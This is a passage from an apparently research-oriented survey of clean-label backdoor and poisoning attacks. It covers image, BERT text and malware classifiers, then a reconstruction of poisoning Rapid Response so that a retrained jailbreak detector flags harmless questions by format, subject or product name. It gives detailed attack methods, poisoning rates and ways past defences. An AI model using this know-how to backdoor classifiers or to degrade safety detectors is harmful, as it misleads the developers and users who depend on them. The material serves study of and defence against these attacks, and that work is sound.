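### A faint signal in one class

In *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) added a faint signal to some training images of the target class. They changed no labels, so the attack is clean-label in the strict sense. Their attacker knows nothing about the network and can alter only some of the images in one class.

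They first tried it on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits with about 6,000 training images per digit. The signal was a gradual brightening from one side of the image to the other, by up to 30 brightness levels. MNIST digits have an almost uniform dark background, so a network can detect this change even though a person would miss it. After training, the researchers added the same signal to test images of the other nine digits and counted how often the network read them as the target digit:

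| Share of the target digit's images altered | Target 2 | Target 4 | Target 7 | Target 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77% | 23% | 28% | 67% |
| 30% | 71% | 67% | 49% | 73% |
| 40% | 85% | 69% | 70% | 91% |

Altering 20% to 40% of one class out of ten poisons about 2% to 4% of the whole training set. The success rate fell quickly when less than 20% of the class was altered. The attacker can also make the signal stronger at test time, when nobody is likely to inspect the images. With 40% of the class altered and a signal twice as strong at test time, the attack succeeded 86% to 99% of the time. The networks still classified more than 97% of unaltered images correctly.

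The second test used photographs of 16 types of German traffic sign, with about 1,000 training images each. The gradual brightening was too hard to detect in such busy pictures, so Barni and colleagues used faint stripes instead. They altered 20% of one sign's images, or a little over 1% of the training set. The average success rate was between 26% and 93%, depending on the target sign and the strength of the signal at test time. These averages cover only the seven signs, out of fifteen, on which the attack worked best, so the rate across all fifteen was lower. Altering more than 20% of the class hardly helped.

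Altering too many images can also be a problem for the attacker, who wants the signal to be sufficient for the target class but not necessary. If nearly every image of the class contains the signal, the network may rely on it and fail to recognise ordinary images of that class, which would reveal the attack.

### Why correct labels cost the attacker more

Training changes a network's weights in small steps, and images that the network gets wrong have the most influence on each step. The usual penalty for one image is ℓ = −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the image's label. If z is the network's score for that label, the image pushes z up with a strength of

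−∂ℓ/∂z = 1 − p

Suppose the target class is "bird". A partly trained network might give a correctly labelled bird a probability of 0.99, so the image pushes the network toward "bird" with a strength of only 0.01, whether or not it contains a trigger. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker might put the trigger on a truck and label it "bird". The network gives that label a probability of perhaps 0.01, so the image pushes with a strength of 0.99, 99 times as much. The mislabelled images have little in common except the trigger, so the network can fit them most easily by treating the trigger as a sign of a bird.

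Early in training, the network is unsure about every image, so a trigger on correctly labelled birds has some influence too. This is probably why the attack works if the attacker alters enough of the class. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, give the same basic explanation for text, where a clean-label sample's content also fits its label.

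Barni and colleagues say their attack needs an order of magnitude more poison than an earlier dirty-label attack. They compare the 20% to 40% of the target class that they poisoned with the 1% to 4% that the earlier attack needed, but don't specify whether the lower figures are shares of one class or of the whole training set. If they are shares of the whole set, the attack on digits needed about as much poison as the earlier one.

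Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, made a fairer comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten equal classes. They poisoned 25 images, or 0.05% of the set, with the same triggers in a dirty-label and a clean-label version:

| Trigger | Success with wrong labels | Success with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 88% | 2.6% |
| Pattern blended into the image | 78% | 1.4% |

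The clean-label versions did exceed 90% once 70% of the target-class images, or 7% of the training set, contained the trigger. But by then the network's accuracy on ordinary images of the target class had dropped from 94% to around 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%. A defender who checked each class separately would probably notice the drop.

### Making the image's own features harder to use

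If a network ignores the trigger because the rest of the image is too easy to classify, an attacker can make the rest harder to classify. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) developed this method in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* after finding that a plain trigger on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images hardly worked. Even with the trigger on 25% of a class (2.5% of the training set), the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. The dirty-label version worked well with about 75 images, or 0.15% of the training set.

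They wanted to keep the labels correct because wrong labels are easy to find. In one test, they hid 100 mislabelled images among the 50,000 training images and used a small classifier, trained on 1,024 trusted images, to look for suspicious ones. The 300 images on which this classifier had the largest errors included about 20 of the poisoned ones, and a person could see at a glance that their labels were wrong.

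Turner and colleagues made images harder to classify, either by using a generative model to blend them towards another class or by changing their pixels to increase a separate network's error on them. They kept the changes small enough that a person would still agree with the label, and then added the trigger.

The version with pixel changes worked better. With a clearly visible trigger and 75 altered images (1.5% of the class and 0.15% of the whole set), it succeeded more than half the time for half of the target classes. A fainter trigger needed about 300 images, or 6% of the class and 0.6% of the set. If the attacker trained with a faint trigger and used a fully visible one at test time, the success rate rose to nearly 100% in every case where the faint trigger had succeeded more than 20% of the time.

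Turner and colleagues also tested their expectation that the network would learn to rely on the trigger. During training, its error on the poisoned images was low, but its error on the same images without the trigger stayed high throughout. The network was therefore relying on the trigger to classify these images.

Making the poisoned images harder to classify helps the attack only up to a point. A little random noise helped, but a lot made it fail. Turner and colleagues suggest that a network trained on very noisy or blurry images learns to follow the trigger only when the image has no other useful features. At test time, the trigger has to outweigh the clear features of another class. Pixel changes may work better because they add features of a wrong class, so the network learns to follow the trigger despite evidence against it.

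Another group tested the blending version on 25% of the target class. Their paper, *HaS-Nets* (2020), reports success rates of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The paper's own defence reduced these to 12% and 11%.

Shafahi and colleagues had used hard images in 2018 without any trigger. In one experiment, they retrained only the last layer of an already trained network to tell dogs from fish, using 1,800 images. They then added a single picture, altered like the frog described earlier so that the network would confuse it with one chosen test photo from the other class. The network misclassified the chosen photo in all 1,099 trials. The setup unusually favoured the attacker, because the last layer had 2,048 weights, more than there were training images, and could fit every image exactly. When the researchers retrained all the layers of a different network,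 a single image wasn't enough, because retraining changed the earlier layers so that the poisoned image no longer resembled the chosen photo to the network. An attack with about 50 poisoned images succeeded up to 60% of the time.

### Choosing a signal that already fits the class

Barni and Turner chose triggers that had nothing to do with the target class. Zeng and colleagues instead computed a signal that a network already associates with the class. They looked for the small change δ that minimises

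Σ ℓ(f(x + δ), t)

Here t is the target class, the sum runs over the attacker's images x of that class, and f is a substitute network that the attacker trains. The resulting pattern makes the network classify birds as birds even more strongly. The victim's network learns the pattern from very few images because the pattern fits features that the network uses for the class anyway.

The attack in *Narcissus* also needs less knowledge. Turner's attacker alters only one class but uses data from the others to work out the changes. The *Narcissus* attacker needs images of the target class and some public images of roughly the same kind, which don't have to share any classes with the victim's data. In the CIFAR-10 test, the public images came from a different collection. The attack still had a success rate of 86% when the substitute network was trained without any images of the target class.

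The full attack succeeded 97% of the time with 25 altered images of birds, which made up 0.5% of the class and 0.05% of the training set. Turner's method succeeded 3% of the time at the same poisoning rate. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, 50 altered images gave a success rate of 86%. They also made up 0.05% of the training set, but 10% of the class. On a set of celebrity faces, three altered pictures out of 12,454 gave a success rate of 99.9%.

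These results depend partly on the researchers tripling the signal's strength for the test images. In training, the signal changed each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels.

A detector that looks for unnaturally fine detail caught every image with the original signal. Zeng and colleagues then computed a smoother signal, and the detector caught only 59% of the images with it. The smoother signal still succeeded 90% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.8%. Another defence looks for training images that a network learns unusually fast, but the network didn't learn the poisoned bird images unusually fast. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, the defence set aside 500 images, none of them poisoned.

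### Where clean-label image attacks stand

More recent work has made the attack cheaper still. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, use a fixed signal that the attacker can work out without any data or a substitute network. He needs images of the target class only to add the signal to them. With the same signal strength in training and testing, they report:

| Training data | Images altered | Share of class | Share of whole set | Success rate |
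|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 0.04% | 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10% | 0.1% | 96% |
| CelebA-8 (faces) | 20 | 0.04% | 0.01% | 100% |
| IN-100 (larger photographs) | 520 | 40% | 0.4% | 84% |

On IN-100, the attacker had to alter 520 images. This was only 0.4% of the whole set but 40% of the class, which matches the largest share that Barni and colleagues altered. With 460 altered images, the success rate dropped to 59%. On CIFAR-10, altering a single image gave a success rate of 74%.

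The attack's success depends heavily on the choice of signal. Random noise of the same strength on the same number of CIFAR-10 images succeeded less than 1% of the time. Success also depends on the type of network. With 20 poisoned images, the success rate was 99% for one network but only 36% for a small vision transformer, a newer design. Poisoning 100 images raised the transformer's rate to only 54%.

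Yang and colleagues also tested older attacks under their own limits, and most of them failed. *Narcissus* succeeded 0.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 97% in its own paper. Their test was harder because it used 20 images instead of 25 and a weaker signal in training, and the signal was not tripled at test time. Small differences in set-up can decide whether a clean-label attack works, so a success rate from one paper is weak evidence for how the attack will do in another setting. The figures for *Checkerboard* also come from the researchers who designed the attack.

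Existing defences did poorly against the attack. PoisonSpot, a 2025 method designed to find clean-label poison, caught 5% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged 74% of the clean ones. Strongly blurring the images stopped the original attack on CIFAR-10, but an attacker who adapted the signal and poisoned 100 images instead of 20 brought the success rate back to between 51% and 71%.

Other recent papers, including *NT-ML* (2025) and *HalluProbe* (2026), still describe clean-label backdoors as generally weaker than dirty-label ones. This is compatible with Yang's results, because a clean-label attack with a carefully chosen trigger can do as well as a dirty-label attack with an arbitrary one. When both use the same arbitrary trigger, the clean-label attack is much harder.

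### Altering every image of a class

All these attackers leave some of the target class untouched so that the network still recognises ordinary images of it. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) altered every image in a class so that the network would fail to recognise ordinary ones. They wanted to help people stop others from training classifiers on their photographs.

Their method adds faint noise that makes a training image very easy to fit. Both the network's weights θ and the noise δ are chosen to reduce the same penalty:

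min_θ E[min_δ ℓ(f(x + δ), y)]

The noise brings p, the probability of the correct label, close to 1. The image's push of 1 − p is then close to zero, so the network learns almost nothing more from it. Turner and colleagues made images harder to classify so that the network would have to rely on the trigger. Here the noise makes the image easy to classify, so the network can do so with little use of the image's real content.

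In one experiment, the researchers added noise to every training image of a bird in CIFAR-10, which is 10% of the training set, and left the other nine classes unchanged. When all the bird images had the same noise, the trained network misclassified almost all clean test images of birds. Giving each image its own noise also worked, but less well. The network did not mistake other classes for birds, and its accuracy on those classes hardly changed.

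With shared noise, the network had learned to recognise birds by the noise, which clean birds don't have. Turner and colleagues saw the same effect when they put their trigger on all 5,000 images of a class. The network then failed on the entire class whenever the trigger was missing, because it had come to require the trigger, as Polygraph's signatures required the red herrings. If the class were a detector's unsafe class, these errors would be false negatives, the harder kind of error to cause for an attacker who writes only that class's training examples.

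However, the attacker needs to poison nearly all of the class. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Huang, Ma and colleagues added shared noise to a random subset of the training images in all ten classes. Accuracy on clean images was 16% when every training image had noise, but 87% when only 80% of them did. That was slightly better than the 84% that a network reached when trained on the clean 20% alone. The network could learn what each class looks like from the clean images.

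One person can sometimes control a whole class, as in face recognition, where each person is a class. In one experiment, researchers added noise to all the training photos of 50 people in a dataset of 10,575 people. The trained network recognised clean photos of these 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. The researchers had computed the noise from photos of different people, so a user wouldn't need access to the rest of the training set.

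The protection is far from complete. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately disturbed images, restored accuracy on a fully altered CIFAR-10 to 79%. The later paper *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) also questions this protection.

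## Text and malware classifiers poisoned with correctly labelled samples

The attacks on image classifiers changed pixels slightly, either to make a picture harder to classify or to add a signal that suited the class. Text and programs allow less freedom, because a reader notices a changed word and a careless change to a program's bytes may stop it from running. Researchers who attack text and malware classifiers have therefore looked closely at which samples to mark and, for malware, what the mark should be.

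Their attackers also mark samples only in the target class. For a spam filter or malware detector, that is the safe class.

### Making a sentence harder to classify

Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, measured how much more poison a text attack needs when the labels are correct. They turned BERT, a pre-trained language model, into several classifiers and used a rare word as the trigger. One classifier labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. A dirty-label attack on it needed fewer than 300 poisoned sentences to succeed every time. With correct labels, the attack needed almost 3,000, or about 5% of the training set.

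The clean-label attack on a spam filter was less effective. It worked reliably only after the attacker had added the trigger word to more than 10,000 legitimate messages. By then the two classes were so unequal in size that the filter's accuracy had dropped from 99% to 53%, which a defender would notice.

Gupta and Krishna then used poisoned samples that were harder to classify, much as Turner and colleagues had done with images. They used existing software that replaces words in a positive sentence until a classifier misclassifies it as negative. In one example, changing "extravagant" to "extreme" was enough. The attacker then adds the trigger word and keeps the label "positive". This attack needed only about a fifth as many poisoned samples, and the spam filter's accuracy stayed at 99%. The attack is strictly clean-label only if the new words preserve the sentence's meaning, which the software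 is designed to ensure.

They also tested defences against this attack. The results for the film review classifier were:

| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary sentences | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 100% |
| Remove improbable words from each input | 58% | 31% |
| Translate all texts into French and back | 90% | 36% |
| Combine 100 classifiers trained on separate parts of the data | 88% | 13% |

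Removing improbable words worked poorly because many ordinary sentences are improbable too. Of the 100 least probable training sentences, only three contained the trigger. In the last defence, each of the 100 classifiers is trained on only a few poisoned sentences, and their combined predictions serve as new labels for a final classifier. The attack's remaining success rate of 13% is close to the 12% of ordinary sentences that the final classifier gets wrong, so the backdoor had probably almost disappeared. This defence lowered accuracy by seven points and required a hundred extra training runs.

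### Choosing samples that are already hard

Kirci and Gursoy found that an attacker doesn't need to rewrite samples if he chooses the right ones. He first trains a substitute classifier on the training set and uses it to estimate the probability that each target-class sample belongs to that class. He then adds the trigger to the samples with the lowest probabilities.

As with images, the samples that are hardest for the model to classify have the most influence on training. Their words don't account for their labels, so the model can reduce its error by relying on the trigger. Some of these samples may already have been mislabelled in the original dataset, which would give the attacker the benefit of a dirty-label attack without changing any labels.

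*A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) credits the idea to 2023 research that picked hard samples by measures such as the model's error on them.

Kirci and Gursoy tested two other rules as well, which choose samples with p just above or just below 0.5. They used two sets of film reviews and one of hateful and harmless comments, with 6,920 to 22,500 training texts each. The victims were BERT, two related models and an LSTM, which is an older type of network. The four triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, a Biblical style and a particular sentence structure. The poisoning rate was 2%. Over all 48 combinations, the results were:

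| Samples chosen | Average success | Combinations in which this choice did best (ties count for each) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 42% | 8 |
| Lowest p | 68% | 24 |
| p just above 0.5 | 55% | 11 |
| p just below 0.5 | 53% | 9 |

The gain varied a lot. When BERT classified long film reviews and the trigger was a rare word, choosing the samples with the lowest p raised the success rate from 6.5% to 94%. For the LSTM, the average success rate over all datasets and triggers rose only from 58% to 61%.

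The overall averages probably overstate the gain. In six of the 48 combinations, the attack never succeeded with random samples, and the classifier's accuracy was exactly 86.0% or 49.9%. This suggests training had failed and the classifier gave every text the same label. The same seems to have happened once with the lowest-p samples. Without these seven combinations, the averages are 49% for random samples and 69% for the lowest-p samples, still a large difference.

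A higher poisoning rate helped more on some datasets than on others. With the Biblical style and the lowest-p samples, the attack on long film reviews succeeded almost every time at a poisoning rate of 1% to 2%. On the comments, its success rate rose from 0% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to 60% at a poisoning rate of 10%.

The substitute classifier can be a different model from the victim. With a fixed sentence as the trigger, samples chosen using BERT gave a 90% success rate against RoBERTa, a related model, on long film reviews, while samples chosen using an LSTM gave only 5%.

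This attacker alters a single class, but he has to read the whole training set to train the substitute. A spammer who can only send mail couldn't do that. The attacker in Gupta and Krishna's work needs less access to the data, because he can prepare his sentences with a classifier trained on different data for the same task.

### Marking harmless programs

Attackers can more easily add samples to the harmless class when the target is a malware detector, because security companies get many of their examples of harmless software from platforms where anyone can submit a file and antivirus engines supply the label. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who submits harmless programs containing a mark. The engines correctly label these programs as harmless, and the attacker later puts the same mark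 into malware.

The main tests used EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 labelled Windows files for training, half of them malicious. For each file, the classifier receives 2,351 numerical features, such as the file's size and how many web addresses it contains. It doesn't run the file or read it directly. A mark is a set of chosen values for a few of these features.

To choose the features, Severi and colleagues used SHAP values, which divide a classifier's output for one file among the file's features. If p is the probability that the file is malware, then

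log(p / (1 − p)) = φ₀ + Σ φⱼ

where φ₀ is a baseline and φⱼ is the contribution of feature j. A positive φⱼ points to malware and a negative one to harmless software. Adding up the sizes of φⱼ over many files shows how much the classifier relies on a feature. A mark on features it ignores would have little effect.

The attacker also has to choose a value for each feature, and the researchers compared three ways of doing so:

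- **Rare values** occur in very few other files, so little in the training data contradicts what the mark teaches.
- **Neutral values** are fairly common but have so far told the classifier little about either class.
- **Blended values** already point to harmless software and occur together in real harmless files. For this version, the attacker chooses features and values together, one pair at a time.

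The next table shows how much marked malware a detector based on decision trees still caught when the mark used eight features. The table includes only malware that the detector caught before the attack.

| Marked training files | Poisoning rate | Rare values | Neutral values | Blended values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.25% | 32% | 31% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 0.5% | 21% | 10% | 37% |
| 6,000 | 1% | 15% | 3% | 24% |
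| 12,000 | 2% | 2% | 0.04% | 18% |

Half of the training files were harmless, so a 1% poisoning rate meant that 2% of the harmless files had the mark. The detector's accuracy on unmarked files changed by less than 0.1 points on average, so ordinary testing would not reveal the backdoor.

The attack was less effective against a neural network, and its success depended more on the size of the mark. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the network detected 37% of malware carrying a neutral 16-feature mark, but less than 2% with a 128-feature mark.

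### What a real program allows

These figures are for an attacker who can set any feature to any value found in harmless training files. In practice, he has to change the program itself without breaking it. Severi and colleagues found only 17 features that their tool could change reliably. With marks limited to these features, at the same 1% rate, the decision-tree detector still caught between 56% and 83% of marked malware in the runs they used to test defences. They report that at a rate of 2%, the restricted attack was about as strong as the unrestricted one at 1%.

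Marking also ruined some of the malware. The researchers tried to mark 100 malicious programs and ran the results in an isolated test system. With the mark designed against the decision trees, only 47 of the 100 could be marked and still behaved maliciously. Marking worked better on harmless programs, 75 of which could be marked, and all 75 still looked harmless. An attacker who writes his own malware could reduce these losses by designing it around the mark.

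The attack also worked on other kinds of files. With a poisoning rate of 1.5%, a detector for malicious PDFs caught only 21% of marked ones on average. With a rate of 2%, a detector for malicious Android apps caught 43% of marked ones, even though the attacker could add features to an app but not remove them.

### Filtering out the marked files

Severi and colleagues tested three filters that search the training data for unusual files or suspicious groups. All three looked only at the 32 most important features. The best was Isolation Forest, which finds data points that are easy to separate from the rest. It was tested on marks made from the 17 changeable features, with 6,000 marked files in the training set. For the decision-tree detector, the results were:

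| Mark | Marked files removed | Clean harmless files removed | Malware caught before filtering | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 6,000 | 11,184 | 59% | 99% |
| Neutral values | 6,000 | 11,480 | 56% | 99% |
| Blended values | 204 | 8,927 | 83% | 84% |

The filter removed every file with a rare or neutral mark but hardly any with a blended one. But the blended mark was also the weakest, so the attacker apparently had to choose between a strong mark and one that is hard to find.

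More recent results suggest that the attacker can often have both. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on two editions of EMBER with a poisoning rate of 1%. They marked either random harmless files or the harmless files most similar to malware. They also added new kinds of mark, including one that combines neutral values that tend to occur together.

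| EMBER edition and mark | Success, random files | Success, malware-like files | Malware-like marked files the filter caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, rare values | 78% | 98% | 100% |
| 2018, blended values | 47% | 87% | 0% |
| 2018, neutral values that occur together | 29% | 79% | 1% |
| 2024, rare values | 16% | 99% | 100% |
| 2024, blended values | 7% | 72% | 3% |
| 2024, neutral values that occur together | 11% | 99% | 10% |

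Malware-like files help for the same reason hard sentences do. Without the mark, the classifier is less sure that the files are harmless. On the 2024 data, the choice of files mattered more than the choice of mark. Utomo and colleagues limited their marks to features that an attacker could plausibly change in a real program, 17 in the 2018 edition and 19 in the 2024 one. Their results are therefore best compared with the 17-feature attack of 2020, although they changed only feature values and built no working programs. The success rates are for detectors trained without the filter.

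Because this attacker writes only harmless files, a defender can limit the search to samples labelled harmless. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) sort these samples into clusters and assume that the largest is clean. They train a classifier on that cluster and all the malicious samples, then repeatedly add the clusters on which it makes the smallest errors. Clusters with the mark tend to come last, because a classifier that hasn't learned to associate the mark with harmless files makes larger errors on them. In tests on network traffic with one type of mark, leaving out the last 20% of clusters reduced the attack's success rate to between 0% and 6.5%.

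The method treats every malicious sample as trustworthy. If the attacker added poisoned samples to the malicious class instead, the defender would train the reference classifier on them.

### The same mark in the other class

Suppose a mark occurs naturally in 30 of EMBER's 300,000 harmless training files and in 30 of its 300,000 malicious ones. An attacker adds it to 6,000 more harmless files. Among files with the mark, harmless ones now outnumber malicious ones 201 to 1, so the mark is strong evidence that a file is harmless.

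An attacker who can write only malware could mark 6,000 malicious files, but the odds would then be 201 to 1 in favour of malware, so the mark would help the detector catch him. Choosing harder samples would make this worse for him, because the detector would learn even more quickly to associate the mark with malware.

An attacker who can poison only the malware class has to rely on a feature's absence to get malware through. In the red herring attack, the attacker put extra tokens into the worm samples used for training and left them out of later worms. Severi and colleagues describe this attack as a forerunner of clean-label poisoning because it needed no control over labels. Their own attacker could add samples to the benign class, so they could use the simpler method of adding the same mark to the training samples and to the later malware.

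How the defender assigns labels also affects which class an attacker can add samples to. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) added small malicious patterns to harmless Android apps, which led antivirus engines to label the apps as malware. An attacker could use this method to get harmless apps into the unsafe class without setting any labels. The labels would be wrong, so the attack would not strictly be clean-label. A detector trained on them could learn to flag other harmless apps.

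## A jailbreak detector made to flag harmless queries

Huang and colleagues attacked Rapid Response, in which a language model writes most of the unsafe samples used to train a jailbreak detector. They got ordinary questions into the training set as examples of jailbreaks, much as Lan and colleagues got harmless apps labelled as malware. The retrained detector then flagged up to 100% of other questions of the same kind.

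### How Rapid Response works

Attackers have broken some new defences for language models within hours of their release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore try to block each new type of jailbreak soon after it first succeeds, instead of looking for a defence that never fails.

In their set-up, a detector checks every query before the language model answers it. The detector misses some jailbreaks, but a slower check of the model's answers can find them afterwards. The defender then takes four steps:

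1. He saves the jailbreak that got through as a reference.
2. He has a language model summarise the reference's strategy and write new jailbreaks that use it to ask for other harmful things. Peng and colleagues call this "proliferation" and generated 1,000 variants for each type of jailbreak.
3. He labels the reference and all its variants as unsafe, adds an equal number of harmless queries, and retrains the detector.
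4. He adjusts the detector's threshold so that it refuses queries at the same rate as before.

Peng and colleagues tested this with six types of jailbreak and three language models. After the defender had seen a single example of each type, the success rate of new jailbreaks of the same types fell by 99.6% on average. For modified types, such as requests in Morse code when the detector had trained on other codes, it fell by 93.6%. When the defender repeated the one example of each type instead of using variants, 12% of jailbreaks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with 1,000 variants per type.

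Some of the variants were harmless requests rather than jailbreaks. In one case, the model was supposed to write a request for instructions for a bomb made from household items, but it wrote one for a device that warns a community of an emergency. The training set had about 1,000 unsafe samples per type, so Peng and colleagues probably didn't filter these out. The detector would then have trained on some harmless requests labelled unsafe, even though nobody was attacking it. Peng and colleagues also warned that attackers who knew about Rapid Response might design attacks around it.

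### How Anthropic uses it

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. They include classifiers that monitor queries and answers, at first only for help with biological weapons. When someone discovers a jailbreak, Anthropic plans to assess its severity and reinforce the classifiers against it within days to weeks. One method it uses, from Peng and colleagues, is to have a language model write many similar jailbreaks and then train a classifier on them.

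Anthropic learns of new jailbreaks mainly by paying outside researchers to report them, monitoring how people use its models, and hiring companies to watch public forums and black markets. In each case, someone outside Anthropic may have written the jailbreak.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes testing the method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier version of the classifiers. Anthropic trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half of the prompts and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one or two hours, but deploying it could take days.

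The new classifier also produced more false positives on some datasets. On the biology questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks that the classifier had begun to block more questions about general biology, and that training on more harmless biology data would probably help.

These documents describe a plan and a test, so they don't show how often Anthropic has used the method since. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still lists rapid response among its safeguards. In July 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocked a known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". Rapid Response is meant for this kind of update, but Anthropic may have used another method here.

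### What the attacker can do

Huang and colleagues study an attacker who submits a small share of the reference jailbreaks. The attacker can rewrite a jailbreak freely as long as it stays harmful and keeps its original goal. The researchers found that the text of a submitted jailbreak could make the generating model write samples of the attacker's choosing instead of variants of that jailbreak. The defender labels everything this model writes as unsafe, including any harmless questions.

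A defender would probably reject submissions that no longer looked like jailbreaks. To check for this, the researchers had a language model judge each submission:

| References | Judged harmful | Judged to have the original goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary jailbreaks | 90% | 89% |
| Poisoned jailbreaks | 97% | 88% |

The poisoned jailbreaks did about as well as ordinary ones, but the test was fairly lenient. The judge read only the text, so the test doesn't show whether the jailbreaks still worked against a language model. The judge was also instructed to count any attempt to manipulate a model as harmful, which may explain why the poisoned jailbreaks scored higher on the first question.

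The detector was Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta with 12 billion parameters. The researchers retrained it on 3,000 WildChat queries labelled safe and 3,000 generated samples labelled unsafe, 1,000 from each of three jailbreak methods. The attacker could poison references for only one method, PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewording a harmful request until it succeeds. Google's Gemini models wrote the variants because GPT and Claude models refused.

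This set-up is a reconstruction of Rapid Response, so the results don't show that the attack would work on Anthropic's own system. Anthropic assesses jailbreaks before responding to them, and hasn't made public how many references it uses or how it checks the variants. Huang and colleagues informed the developers whose systems they thought the attack might affect, and received approval to publish.

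### From 18 jailbreaks to 60 training samples

Huang and colleagues define the poisoning rate as a share of all 6,000 training samples, so a rate of 1% means 60 poisoned samples. The attacker can submit only references, and the generating model writes several samples from each.

There are 300 PAIR references and 1,000 PAIR samples, so each reference leads to an average of

k = 1,000 / 300 ≈ 3.33

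samples. For a poisoning rate p in a training set of N samples, the attacker needs to poison

r = pN / k = (0.01 × 6,000) / 3.33 = 18

references. These make up 6% of the PAIR references and 2% of the references for all three methods.

The exact number of poisoned samples depends on chance. To get 1,000 samples from 300 references, the defender uses 200 of them three times and 100 of them four times. If Y of the attacker's 18 references are among those used four times, the number of poisoned samples is

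X = 3 × 18 + Y

Y can be anything from 0 to 18, so X lies between 54 and 72. On average, a third of the 18 references get the extra use, so Y averages 6 and X averages 60. X will usually be within about four of 60.

The stated rates are upper limits because they assume that the generating model writes what the attacker wants every time. If it did so 80% of the time, the 18 references would produce about 48 poisoned samples, or 0.8% of the training set.

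An attacker could have far more influence if the defender had fewer references. When Peng and colleagues tested one example of each of six jailbreak types, each example led to about 1,000 of the 12,000 training samples. Samples generated from a single poisoned jailbreak could then make up 8% of the training set. Huang and colleagues write that one submission can expand into hundreds of poisoned samples. That would be true with so few references, but in their own experiments each submission produced three or four.

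### Questions in a particular format

The researchers first tried to make the detector flag everything written in a certain format. They took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and rewrote them in five formats, including JSON, YAML and HTML, which computers use for structured data and web pages. The poisoned samples were harmless questions in the targeted format, and the poisoning rate was 1%.

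| Targeted format | False positives in that format, MMLU | False positives in that format, GPQA | Highest rate in any other format, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 91% | 85% | 2% |
| Multiple choice | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| JSON | 100% | 98% | 8% |
| HTML | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |
| YAML | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |

Without poisoning, the false positive rate was about 0% for every format, before and after retraining. The attacker's examples all came from MMLU, but results on GPQA were almost the same, so the detector had learned to respond to the format and not just to the kind of question in the poisoned samples.

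The effect mostly stayed within the targeted format. The main exception was multiple choice, where the detector also flagged over a fifth of the MMLU questions in plain text and YAML, and 29% of the GPQA questions in HTML. The rewritten questions may still have resembled multiple-choice questions.

The clean-label attacks on images and text made their samples harder to classify, but Huang and colleagues don't need to do this. An exam question labelled as a jailbreak already produces a large error in the detector, which training can easily correct by using the format as a feature.

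### Questions on a particular subject

An attacker may want to make a language model useless for one field. In the next experiment, the poisoned samples were MMLU questions on a single subject. The researchers removed the multiple-choice layout from them so that the detector wouldn't learn the format instead. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the false positive rates were:

| Targeted subject | False positive rate on that subject |
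|---|---|
| Professional law | 98% |
| Econometrics | 96% |
| International law | 75% |
| Machine learning | 73% |
| High school biology | 47% |

The false positive rate averaged 78% on the targeted subjects and 4.7% on the others, while detectors retrained without poison had rates near zero. The effect spread further from some subjects than from others. Targeting econometrics also caused many false positives in related fields such as machine learning. In an experiment targeting professional law, the rate was at least 98% on that subject and between 8% and 28% on international law.

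A developer might not recognise such a result as an attack, because detectors sometimes flag harmless questions on sensitive subjects anyway. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" in June 2026 and being switched to a weaker model by its safety filter. The question got a normal answer soon afterwards, and there is no sign that poisoning was involved. Anthropic's own test also showed that retraining on new jailbreaks can raise false positives in biology by a few percentage points without an attacker. A jump to 98% in professional law would be much harder to explain, but the developer would have to test that subject separately to see it.

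### Questions that mention a particular name

Shafahi and colleagues described a retailer that wanted a spam filter to block a competitor's email. Similarly, a company might want a language model to refuse any query mentioning a rival's product. Huang and colleagues tested this with the names of the AI assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The poisoned samples were harmless queries containing the targeted name.

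The attack almost always worked on the targeted name, but its effect on the other names varied a lot between set-ups. One difference was the batch size, which is the number of samples the detector processes before each change to its weights. Another was where the attacker's harmless queries came from. The main results were:

| Set-up | Targeted name | False positives, targeted name | False positives, other names |
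|---|---|---|---|
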